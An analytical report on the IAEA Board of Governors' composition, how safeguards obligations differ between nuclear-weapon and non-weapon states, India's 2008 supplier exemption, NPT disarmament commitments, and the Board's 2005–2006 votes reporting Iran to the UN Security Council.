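The states that resisted enlargement had arguments that were not only self-interested. They could say that an executive body needs members who know the subject and can reach decisions, and that permanent members provide continuity. But Article VI favors countries with developed nuclear industries, and their diplomats do not necessarily know more about the subject. A state with no reactors can send a trained physicist as its governor, and the Agency's own staff provide much of the technical analysis.

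The argument based on contributions has weakened over time because the Agency never became a large supplier of nuclear material. Money still matters, and large contributors could withhold it if they lost influence. But by 1983 the United States no longer cited financial support in its own argument. A rule based on contributions would also have excluded countries too poor to pay much from designated seats, however well they met their other obligations.

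Speed is a stronger argument, though it applies to the Board's size, not to who sits on it. In the mid-1980s the United States circulated a paper arguing that a Board of 44 members would cost more, make consultations harder for the chair and become less of an executive body and more of a legislative one. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that wider membership would improve transparency and ease the pressure on the chair.

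A small Board could also be mostly elected. In 1969 the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) proposed 31 members, with four seats for weapon states and 27 divided among regions. A government worried about efficiency could have supported that plan.

Critics' best argument is that the Board's work has changed. In 1977 the Philippines pointed out that the drafters of Article VI could not have known how large the safeguards required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would become. Suppliers have an obvious claim to be heard on how uranium is distributed, but a decision on whether a non-weapon state has broken its promises affects every country that has made the same promises, including those that rarely have a vote. Some designated members, such as Germany and Japan, are subject to the same inspections, but most inspected states still have no regular part in the Board's decisions.

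The way designated members are chosen is harder to defend than having them on the Board. In 2015 Iran complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". That description largely fits the annual designation, although Iran had an interest in weakening a Board that had acted against it. Publishing the reasons for each designation would keep experienced states on the Board and not require amending the Statute.

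### Who is responsible for the stalemate

Mayhew concludes that developing countries have mostly pressed for expansion while developed ones have resisted or delayed it, which is a fair account of the years from 1977 to 1999. By 1981 the United States and Canada were saying openly that the Board did not need to grow. Seeking consensus strengthened their position because it let a minority hold up a change that the Statute allows two-thirds of the Conference to approve. Senegal complained about this in 1978 and recalled that the 1970 amendment had passed by a vote.

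The states asking for seats never forced a vote of their own. Africa and the Middle East and South Asia had 41 members between them in 1977, and an amendment needed 73 acceptances to take effect, so they depended on Latin America and others. Latin American governments were sympathetic but wanted a study. Pakistan kept promoting two extra seats while a larger group preferred five, and in 1997 the African Group and one African state, Morocco, had rival amendments before the Conference. India had less to gain from change because it already had a designated seat. These divisions made resistance easier, but the developed countries would probably have resisted a united request too.

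Responsibility has shifted since 1999. The table compares the 125 states on the 1997 draft list with the acceptances that Overheid.nl recorded up to April 2026.

| Area on the 1997 draft list | States listed | States that have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 23 | 23 |
| Eastern Europe | 20 | 15 |
| North America | 2 | 1 |
| Latin America | 20 | 8 |
| Africa | 27 | 9 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 18 | 5 |
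| Far East | 7 | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 1 |

The other six acceptances came from states not on that list. Every Western European country has accepted, but only a third of African countries have. Of the five countries that began the campaign in 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. Sudan, which presented the African Group's amendment in 1997, has not accepted either. Three of the five acceptances in the Middle East and South Asia came from Israel, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which that regional group had not admitted.

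Eight of the thirteen states designated to the Board for 2025–26 have accepted the amendment, a higher proportion than among the rest of the membership. Australia, China, India, Russia and the United States have not, though the United States has defended the 1999 resolution in the General Conference as the appropriate way to change the Board. None of the five has a veto over the amendment, and the 52 acceptances still needed could all come from other countries.

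Inaction by developing countries is therefore enough to explain why the count is still so low, though it does not prove that they oppose a larger Board. Ratification takes parliamentary time, and the amendment would cut the average fifteen-year wait for a seat by only two years. Some governments now consider the amendment outdated, and Iran wants a complete redesign, while most states outside the area groups want the existing text to take effect. Arab governments face a further difficulty because the amendment requires a place for Israel. Even with 122 acceptances, the Board would stay at 35 seats until nine-tenths of those voting agreed on what that place should be.

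## Inspection duties and promises that differ between weapon and non-weapon states

A larger Board would not change inspection duties, which are set by each state's agreement with the Agency. Nearly all non-weapon states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the five weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, and India, Israel and Pakistan have older agreements that cover only particular facilities, material or equipment. A state can also adopt an Additional Protocol, which gives the Agency more information and usually wider access.

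An enrichment plant shows the practical difference. It raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors. The same kind of centrifuge can also enrich uranium to about 90 per cent for weapons. A plant that produces 100 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4 per cent can supply four or five large reactors. Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners, runs centrifuge plants in two non-weapon states, Germany and the Netherlands, and two weapon states, the United Kingdom and the United States.

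### The plant under a comprehensive agreement

In Germany, the plant would come under a comprehensive agreement. The Agency's standard text for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. It turns the treaty's general duty into detailed rules and obliges the Agency to ensure that safeguards cover all the country's peaceful nuclear material. Inspectors aim to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. For low-enriched uranium, that amount contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The example plant ships about 4,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, so inspectors have to notice a loss of less than 2 per cent.

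The operator gives the Agency the plant's design, which inspectors check on site. The operator then keeps accounts of all the uranium that enters and leaves. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock, should come to zero, and the Agency judges whether measurement error can explain any remainder. Inspectors weigh cylinders, take samples and check seals and cameras. They can also enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year, under rules that countries with centrifuge technology worked out with the Agency in 1983. These visits let them look for altered pipework without learning much about the machines.

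INFCIRC/153 also caps routine inspections. A plant handling uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent can receive at most 100 + 0.4E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's annual output, or its stock if that is larger, in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The example plant's product comes to 100,000 × 0.04² = 160 effective kilograms, so the cap is 164 inspector-days, plus a few more for its waste uranium. If the plant began enriching above 5 per cent, the cap would become 30√E or 450 inspector-days, whichever is larger.

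NTI's *Treaty Verification* (2025), a tutorial by an American non-profit, distinguishes these routine visits from ad hoc inspections, which can check a state's first declaration, and from special inspections. The Agency can request a special inspection when it thinks it has too little information. It has rarely done so. Romania invited one in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

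After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Agency had concentrated on the facilities Iraq declared. The Board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540.

The Protocol changes fairly little at the German plant itself and mainly affects the rest of the country. The government must also declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, under what the Agency calls complementary access. Inspectors already at the plant can ask to see other buildings on its site within two hours. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium. These powers help them look for an undeclared second plant.

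### The plant in a weapon state, or in India

The British government offers nuclear plants in England to the Agency, which decides whether to inspect them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* attributes this arrangement to non-weapon states' fear that compulsory inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the same explanation for the American offer, which the Senate approved in 1980.

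The Agency has selected Urenco's British site at Capenhurst for inspection, and its inspectors do much the same work there as in Germany. But the agreement allows the British government to withdraw material from safeguards. The government could also build another enrichment plant for its weapons programme without telling the Agency, and this would break neither the agreement nor the treaty.

In India or Pakistan, a plant built without foreign help can stay outside safeguards altogether, and both countries have such plants. Their agreements follow INFCIRC/66, rules from the 1960s that are binding only when a particular agreement incorporates them (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A foreign supplier can insist on safeguards for a reactor or a shipment of fuel, and these then also apply to nuclear material produced with it. INFCIRC/66 agreements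 are stricter in one respect, because they rule out any military use of the items they cover, while comprehensive agreements under INFCIRC/153 let a state remove material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use such as submarine fuel.

The Additional Protocol does not close these gaps. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024) records that all five weapon states and one of the three states with facility-specific agreements, India, have a protocol in force. But counting protocols makes the two classes of state look more equal than they are, because the protocols differ in content. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, India's protocol, like those of China and Russia, covers providing information but not complementary access.

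### Where the inspectors go

According to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, the Agency's safeguards report for 2025 covers 190 states. Inspectors made nearly 3,000 field visits to more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. The Agency words its yearly conclusion differently for each kind of agreement.

| Type of agreement | States in 2025 | What the Agency concluded |
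|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with an outdated protocol for states holding little material | 11 | No conclusion |
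| Voluntary offer | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
| Facility-specific | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |

Iran, which the IAEA assessed separately, accounts for the rest of the total. Sada El-Balad names only India and Pakistan in the last row, but the numbers are consistent with including Israel, which the IAEA put in that group for 2024.

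The eleven states without a conclusion are an exception to the usual contrast between weapon and non-weapon states. As non-weapon states, they all have the stricter type of agreement, but their agreements suspend most inspection because they have declared little or no nuclear material. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a revised text, which these governments have still not adopted.

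Among states with nuclear industries, inspection effort differs greatly between weapon and non-weapon states. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Agency has usually selected only about a dozen facilities for inspection across the five weapon states, although those states have more than half of the world's power reactors. Most of the remaining work is in non-weapon states with large civilian industries, such as Japan, Canada and Germany.

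This allocation makes sense for an agency with a limited budget, because visiting a French reactor cannot show whether France has nuclear weapons. But it undermines the commercial reason for the voluntary offers. A German or Japanese company must admit inspectors every year, while most of its American, Chinese and Russian competitors only have to be available for selection.

### The Non-Aligned Movement's complaints

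The Non-Aligned Movement's members that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a group that does not include India and Pakistan, make joint statements at the treaty's meetings. The group's positions appear in the Movement's *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper for the latest review conference, and its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), which Indonesia delivered at the conference on 4 May.

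**Weapon programmes outside safeguards.** Both documents call for the weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards. The working paper gives three purposes: checking that these states do not pass on nuclear weapons, recording how much material they have as a baseline for disarmament, and preventing nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty.

Copying the German agreement would achieve only part of this. It would stop a weapon state from moving civilian material into its weapons programme, but INFCIRC/153 covers peaceful material, and a weapon state keeps much of its material in military use. The Movement's request that weapon states hand over surplus military material for permanent verification is better suited to disarmament, and the treaty's parties supported such a step in 2010. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the Agency worked on a method for inspectors to check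 material from warheads without learning how the weapons were made, but the two governments never used it.

Cost is a practical objection to full safeguards in the weapon states. Their reactors outnumber those in the rest of the world, so the Agency would need many more inspectors. The Movement also wants the Agency to balance inspections with its promotional work and to respect members' differing financial obligations. These demands are compatible with full safeguards only if the weapon states pay for their own inspections, which the working paper does not propose.

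States disagree over whether voluntary inspection measures should become duties. The Non-Aligned Movement insists on a "clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures" and, in its 2026 statement, calls comprehensive agreements "the universal standard for verification". The European Union considers the current standard to be a comprehensive agreement together with an Additional Protocol. The disagreement matters because only the Protocol gives inspectors good ways to look for undeclared plants.

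The Movement is right about the law. A state is bound by a Protocol only if it has concluded one, and 44 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had not brought one into force by the end of 2025. But states are under pressure to accept one. Since 2011, the main exporting governments have generally required buyers to have a Protocol, or a regional equivalent, before selling them enrichment technology. The Agency also cannot give its strongest conclusion about a state without one.

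In a paper on tailoring inspections to each country, IAEA (2014) committed its staff to a non-discriminatory approach for all states "with the same type of safeguards agreement". Japan can therefore expect the same treatment as Brazil, but neither can ask for the treatment that China gets under a different type of agreement.

The Movement asks every state outside the treaty, including Israel, to join it as a non-weapon state and open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Israel's inspection agreement covers a small research reactor at Soreq but not the one at Dimona, which most outside experts believe made the plutonium for its weapons. The Agency cannot inspect Dimona unless Israel consents, and Israel's neighbours consider this unfair.

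The complaint is stronger against the governments that made promises about Israel. In 1995 the treaty's parties adopted a resolution, sponsored by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, calling for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The Movement regards the resolution as an essential part of the deal that extended the treaty. A UN conference on the zone has since held six sessions. In its statement, the Movement notes that Russia, the United Kingdom, China and France attend, urges the United States to do the same, and asks Israel to take part.

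### India's exemption

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India access to civilian nuclear trade, although India had not joined the treaty. The group is made up of exporting governments and agrees its rules by consensus. It was formed after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 its members agreed that, outside the five weapon states, they would sell reactors and fuel only to countries with all their nuclear activities under safeguards. The treaty's parties endorsed the same condition in 1995.

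The exemption took three years to negotiate:

1. In July 2005 the American president, George W. Bush, and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation.
2. In March 2006 India offered to place 14 of its 22 reactors, including some under construction, under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 already had safeguards arrangements.
3. On 1 August 2008 the IAEA Board approved an agreement for the civilian facilities, based on INFCIRC/66.
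4. On 6 September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the full-scope condition. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that had wanted stricter terms.

India promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, sign an Additional Protocol, avoid spreading enrichment technology and support a treaty to end the production of material for weapons. It did not have to stop producing such material itself. It has since bought uranium from Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia, among others. An enrichment plant near Mysore and the eight reactors that India left off its list remain outside safeguards.

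Supporters could point out that India had never signed the treaty and so had not broken it, and that the deal brought inspectors into eight more reactors. Isolation had not made India give up its weapons in 34 years. These are good reasons to negotiate with India, but they don't explain why the suppliers asked for so little in return. Imported fuel lets India use more of its own scarce uranium for weapons, and inspectors at the civilian reactors cannot prevent this. It is hard to say how much difference this has made, since Pakistan has built an arsenal of similar size without an exemption.

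The damage to the treaty's bargain is clearer. South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined the treaty, and Argentina and Brazil opened all their nuclear activities to inspection. All three had to meet a condition for nuclear trade that India did not. In its working paper, the Movement now demands that parties observe "without exception" the ban on transfers to states outside the treaty.

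The suppliers also set no general test that another country could meet. Pakistan sought similar treatment and did not get it, but China kept building reactors there, claiming that an agreement made before China joined the group covered them. India had a large market and American support, and it voted against Iran on the IAEA Board while negotiating its own deal. Under a rule with published criteria, the suppliers could have asked India, Israel and Pakistan for the same concessions. Instead, in 2008 they rewarded the country that the most powerful supplier wanted as a partner.

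### The promise to disarm

The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and the number rose to a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, including those of the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. This fall of more than four-fifths from the peak is the weapon states' best evidence that they have taken disarmament seriously.

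Recent figures are less favourable. The total number of warheads was 54 lower than in January 2025, but the number in military stockpiles for potential use rose by about 130, to 9,745. The total still fell because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and there were about 180 fewer of these as the United States and Russia continued to take apart old weapons. About 4,012 warheads were deployed with operational forces, and SIPRI's summary of the same chapter, *World nuclear forces* (2026), puts 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert.

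All nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their weapons in 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Most earlier reductions came from agreements between these two countries, so its expiry removes the main way anybody has kept the promise to disarm.

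It is harder to tell whether the weapon states have broken Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the article requires negotiations but sets no limit on warheads. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said in an advisory opinion that the duty includes concluding negotiations on disarmament. In 2000 the five weapon states joined a consensus document with an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Neither the opinion nor the document set a deadline. A weapon state can therefore keep modernising its arsenal for decades and still claim to be acting in good faith. The Board, however, can quickly question a non-weapon state that fails to declare a few kilograms of uranium.

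The treaty's review conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026, gave non-weapon states little on this point. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, produced four versions of a final document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). He could not get consensus on any of them and called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", the Arms Control Association reports. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure mainly on the dispute over Iran, and adds that China, Iran and Russia blocked Viet's fallback proposal to agree on a better review process.

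A successful conference would not have changed much either. *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the draft as a modest text that reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, and blames the five weapon states for the lack of new commitments. Rauf complains in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that the parties could not agree on "a single substantive sentence about nuclear disarmament". That is a fair description of the result, but the dispute over Iran also blocked sentences that most governments accepted.

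### The promise of peaceful technology

The Agency pays for safeguards mainly from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute. Its technical cooperation fund, which supports projects such as cancer treatment and crop research in developing countries, relies on voluntary contributions. In the early 2020s safeguards received roughly €150 million a year from the regular budget, while the fund's annual target was about €90 million. Members have usually paid more than 90% of that target. A member that falls two years behind on its regular budget contributions can lose its vote in the General Conference, but there is no such penalty for giving nothing to the fund.

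The gap is smaller than these two figures suggest, because the regular budget also supports peaceful uses. In 2023 the IAEA spent about €35 million of that budget on nuclear power, the fuel cycle, capacity building and related management. The budget also pays for work on food, health and water, and for the staff who run technical cooperation. Including these, spending on peaceful uses is at least comparable to spending on safeguards. Developing countries have a stronger complaint about the reliability of funding than about the amount, because their projects, unlike inspections, depend on donors' goodwill.

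Technical cooperation is also a weak reward for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Agency offers it to its members under its own Statute, so India and Pakistan can receive it without joining the treaty. The treaty's own reward should be easier access to nuclear trade, and the Movement argues that exporters have no right to restrict sales to a state with a comprehensive agreement.

Suppliers restrict sales, especially of enrichment technology. They have a security reason, since a state could legally build enrichment plants under inspection, withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice and then build a bomb quickly. Most non-weapon states can still buy reactors and fuel, and a few, including Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, enrich uranium themselves. The promise of technology has therefore been kept better than the promise of disarmament, though a country that wants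 to start enriching now will find it harder than those that began decades ago.

### The case for unequal duties

Supporters of the treaty's two classes can point out that safeguards check that a state is not making nuclear weapons, and the weapon states never promised not to make them. The treaty limits safeguards in non-weapon states to verifying the obligations those states accepted, a limit that the Non-Aligned Movement's *Verification* (2025) also stresses.

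The weapon states did promise not to pass on nuclear weapons and to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty has no provision for checking either promise in those states. The difference in promises explains why American inspections would not be the same as German ones, but not why the Agency has no regular way to verify the promises that the United States did make.

A stronger defence is that non-weapon states gain most from inspections of one another. Argentina is safer because inspectors visit Brazil's enrichment plant, and Brazil is safer because they inspect Argentina. The two countries were once rivals with secret nuclear programmes, and each would have reason to keep these inspections even if China or France did nothing about disarmament. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty helped keep the number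 down, as did alliances, cost and domestic politics.

How much reassurance a country gets from the treaty depends on where it is. Egypt gets little reassurance about Israel, and two nuclear-armed states in Bangladesh's region, India and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. Germany and Japan have American protection as well as inspected neighbours. Even for Argentina and Brazil, the benefit justifies their own restraint but not permanent arsenals elsewhere. The same inspections would work just as well if the weapon states were disarming.

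Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, defended the arrangement in "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" (*Foreign Policy*, 1985). He argued that most governments accepted unequal status because they thought the spread of nuclear weapons would make them less secure. They knew what they were accepting, since the treaty sets out the two classes of state openly, and they were free to stay outside it, as India did.

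Consent is a serious argument, especially for countries that could have built weapons and chose not to. It is weaker for those that joined under pressure from an ally or because they needed nuclear imports. The argument also depends on what the countries agreed to. When Nye wrote, the treaty's original 25-year term still had ten years to run, so the non-weapon states had accepted unequal duties only until they could judge whether the weapon states had kept their promises.

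### What the 1995 extension changed

The 1995 conference could extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for several fixed periods. The decision needed a majority of the parties and would bind all of them. Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had more than a hundred sponsors. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred successive periods of 25 years, which would have brought another decision in about 2020. The conference adopted indefinite extension without a vote, so there is no formal count of how many governments agreed reluctantly.

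In return, non-weapon states got a stronger review process, the resolution on the Middle East, and a set of principles that called for a nuclear test ban by 1996 and immediate talks on ending the production of weapon material. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, sixteen months after the conference, which suggests that the approaching decision had given non-weapon states influence. But the test ban has still not entered into force, the talks on weapon material have produced no treaty, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

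The timing of these exchanges favoured the weapon states. They got the permanent treaty at once, while the non-weapon states received commitments that would take years to fulfil. Since then, non-weapon states have had to seek further promises at conferences that work by consensus, where any of the five weapon states can refuse. They obtained two long lists of promises, in 2000 and 2010. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds continued rhetorical support for the treaty but weak follow-through.

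Non-weapon states gave up some leverage when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. Few could have convincingly threatened to let the treaty expire, because that would have released their neighbours from inspection as well as themselves. A 25-year extension would not have forced anyone to disarm, but it would have let a majority demand a specific step, such as bringing the test ban into force, before agreeing to another term. Indefinite extension removed that option and left each state with the much riskier one of withdrawing alone.

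Non-weapon states can still refuse new duties, such as the wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. The weapon states want those inspections, so a refusal gets more of their attention than the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 non-weapon states voted to adopt in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Egypt has linked its refusal to Israel's position, and Brazil has linked its own to slow disarmament. Neither has won a concession this way, and inspectors meanwhile have fewer ways to reassure these countries' neighbours.

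## How the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2005 and 2006

In 2005 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and in 2006 it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, both times on proposals from Britain, France and Germany. Iran portrayed the campaign against it as an attempt to keep nuclear technology from developing countries, while American officials pointed out that the majority came from every region. Readers can test part of this dispute by using lists of how each member voted to check whether the result would have changed without the designated members.

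### Two grounds for a report

The IAEA Statute gives the Agency two grounds for taking a case to the Council. Article XII.C covers non-compliance, meaning a breach of the obligations that inspectors check. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the Agency's safeguards department until 2005, divides the procedure into steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. Together with the text of the article, they run as follows:

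1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, through the head of the safeguards department.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to correct it immediately.
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The Board can take its own three steps together or one after another. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. A country that needs little help from the Agency can tolerate these penalties, so the report to the Council is usually the most serious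 step.

Article III.B.4 requires the Agency to notify the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, mainly those of international peace and security. The article does not require a breach, so in principle the Board could notify the Council about a state that had complied fully with its safeguards agreement but still caused enough alarm to warrant it.

Under both articles, the Agency or the Board "shall" report, but the Board judges whether the condition for reporting exists. The Statute does not define non-compliance or set a deadline. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, as under others based on INFCIRC/153, the Board "may", but need not, report a state if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons.

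Governments and analysts could therefore disagree about whether the Board had to report Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* describes notifying the Security Council as a requirement once the Board has found non-compliance. Minty (2006), South Africa's governor on the Board, argued in *IAEA meeting on implementation of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons safeguards agreement* that the Board had discretion.

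### What Iran had concealed and what it had suspended

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a large centrifuge plant at Natanz. Inspectors visited it in February 2003 and began to reconstruct the programme's history. In a report of 10 November 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, described years of undeclared work. Iran had imported uranium without telling the Agency, fed some of it into test centrifuges, enriched very small amounts with lasers and separated a little plutonium. It had also failed to declare places where it processed and stored the material.

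The quantities were far too small for a bomb, and the Agency had so far found no evidence that the work was part of a weapons programme. But Iran had hidden its centrifuge research for eighteen years, so inspectors could not assume they had found everything.

The Board deplored these breaches in November 2003 without using the word "non-compliance". Langenbach, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that the Board first used the word in September 2005. Until then, the United States had pressed for a referral, but Britain, France and Germany had withheld their support while they negotiated with Iran.

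Those negotiations were about suspending work that Iran was legally free to do. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. After disputes over what the suspension covered, the four governments made a fuller agreement in Paris in November 2004. Iran promised to stop making, importing, assembling, installing, testing and operating centrifuges while the talks lasted. It also stopped conversion at its plant near Isfahan, which turns processed uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges use. The Europeans hoped a package of incentives would persuade Iran to give up enrichment permanently.

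Iran restarted the Isfahan plant in August 2005, and the talks collapsed. On 11 August the Board asked Iran to restore the full suspension. When Iran did not, the three European governments joined the American push for a referral.

### The finding of September 2005

The Europeans first proposed to refer Iran to the Council immediately, but too many members objected. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said the sponsors had changed their draft to accommodate partners who wanted more time for diplomacy. An American official told the Arms Control Association that the sponsors had also dropped the idea of requiring another report from ElBaradei by November, and that some members might have found a deadline too provocative.

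The Board's resolution, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005), made two findings. The first was that the breaches described in November 2003 constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C. The second, in the language of Article III.B.4, was that Iran's concealment, the nature of its activities and the resulting lack of confidence in its intentions had raised questions within the Security Council's competence. The Board said it would address the timing and content of the report to the Council later.

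Using both articles gave the sponsors a stronger case than either would have alone. Iran could say that it had corrected many of its old breaches, and the Board acknowledged "good progress" on this in the resolution. But the second finding rested partly on what inspectors still could not explain after two and a half years, and it did not depend on whether the breaches continued.

The Board adopted the resolution on 24 September by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. The vote was confidential, but the Iranian news agency Mehr published a list of how members voted. Lewis (2005), in *IAEA BoG Refers Iran … Kinda*, found that the list matched reports from two other news agencies. An Iranian delegate called the vote a failure for the West. ElBaradei was encouraged that the issue "remains very much here in Vienna".

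### Why Russia and China changed their votes

During the autumn, the United States and the Europeans concentrated on Russia, which could veto any action in the Council and had influence in Tehran. They supported its proposal to enrich Iranian uranium at a jointly owned plant in Russia. According to Kerr's *IAEA Unlikely to Refer Iran to Security Council*, an American official said that Washington expected Iran to refuse and that a refusal would make Russia more likely to support the American position. American officials also thought China would soften its position if Russia did.

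The sponsors put off a referral again in November. On 3 January 2006, Iran told the Agency that it would resume research on centrifuges. A few days later, Iran removed the Agency's seals with inspectors present, which ended what was left of the suspension. Britain, France and Germany called a special meeting of the Board.

On 30 January, ministers from the United States, Russia, China and the three European countries agreed on a compromise. According to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board would ask ElBaradei to report Iran's case to the Council, but the Council would take no action until after the Board's regular meeting in March. The United States got the case onto the Council's agenda. Russia got another month for its enrichment proposal, and neither Russia nor China had to agree to sanctions.

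This exchange is the best-documented reason for the change of vote. Iran's decision in January also made abstention harder to defend, since Russia wanted the suspension restored. The day after the ministers met, the Agency's safeguards chief, Olli Heinonen, reported evidence that the programme might have a military side. His report may have confirmed the decision to change the vote, but it came too late to have caused it.

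On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to have Iran reported to the Security Council. ElBaradei wrote to the Council the same day. The United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006) passed on his letter with all the Agency's reports and resolutions on Iran. The Board had asked him to inform only the Council, although Article XII.C also requires a report to all members and the General Assembly. In September 2026 the Board named all three recipients, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

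### How the Non-Aligned Movement divided

The table combines the roll calls in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) with the Movement's membership at the time. Brazil, China and Mexico were observers in the Movement, not members.

| Vote | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| For, members of the Movement | Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru, Singapore | Colombia, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, India, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Yemen |
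| For, other states | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Greece, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Russia, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Against, members of the Movement | Venezuela | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
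| Abstained, members of the Movement | Algeria, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Viet Nam, Yemen | Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya, South Africa |
| Abstained, other states | Brazil, China, Mexico, Russia | – |

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement voted 5 to 1 for the September 2005 resolution, with 8 abstentions, and 8 to 3 for the February 2006 resolution, with 5 abstentions. The five in favor in September were Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore. *India Blinked*, an opinion article by Dilip Hiro in Outlook India, counts only India and Singapore as defectors in that vote, and treats all twelve countries that abstained as members, though only eight were.

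In the February 2006 vote, every state that voted against or abstained belonged to the Movement, but half of the Movement's members on the Board voted to report Iran. The Movement had no common position strong enough to keep its members voting together. In October 2005, a source from Malaysia, which then chaired the Movement, told Kerr that an early referral would be counterproductive but that the Movement might eventually support one if Iran kept failing to cooperate.

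The change in the Board's membership between the two votes did not help the sponsors. Dawn's *EU-US camp shrinks at IAEA* (2005) reported that ten of the 35 members changed five days after the September vote, and that the new members included Belarus, Cuba and Syria. Of the ten departing members, five had voted for the September resolution and five had abstained. Of their successors, five voted for the February resolution, two voted against and three abstained.

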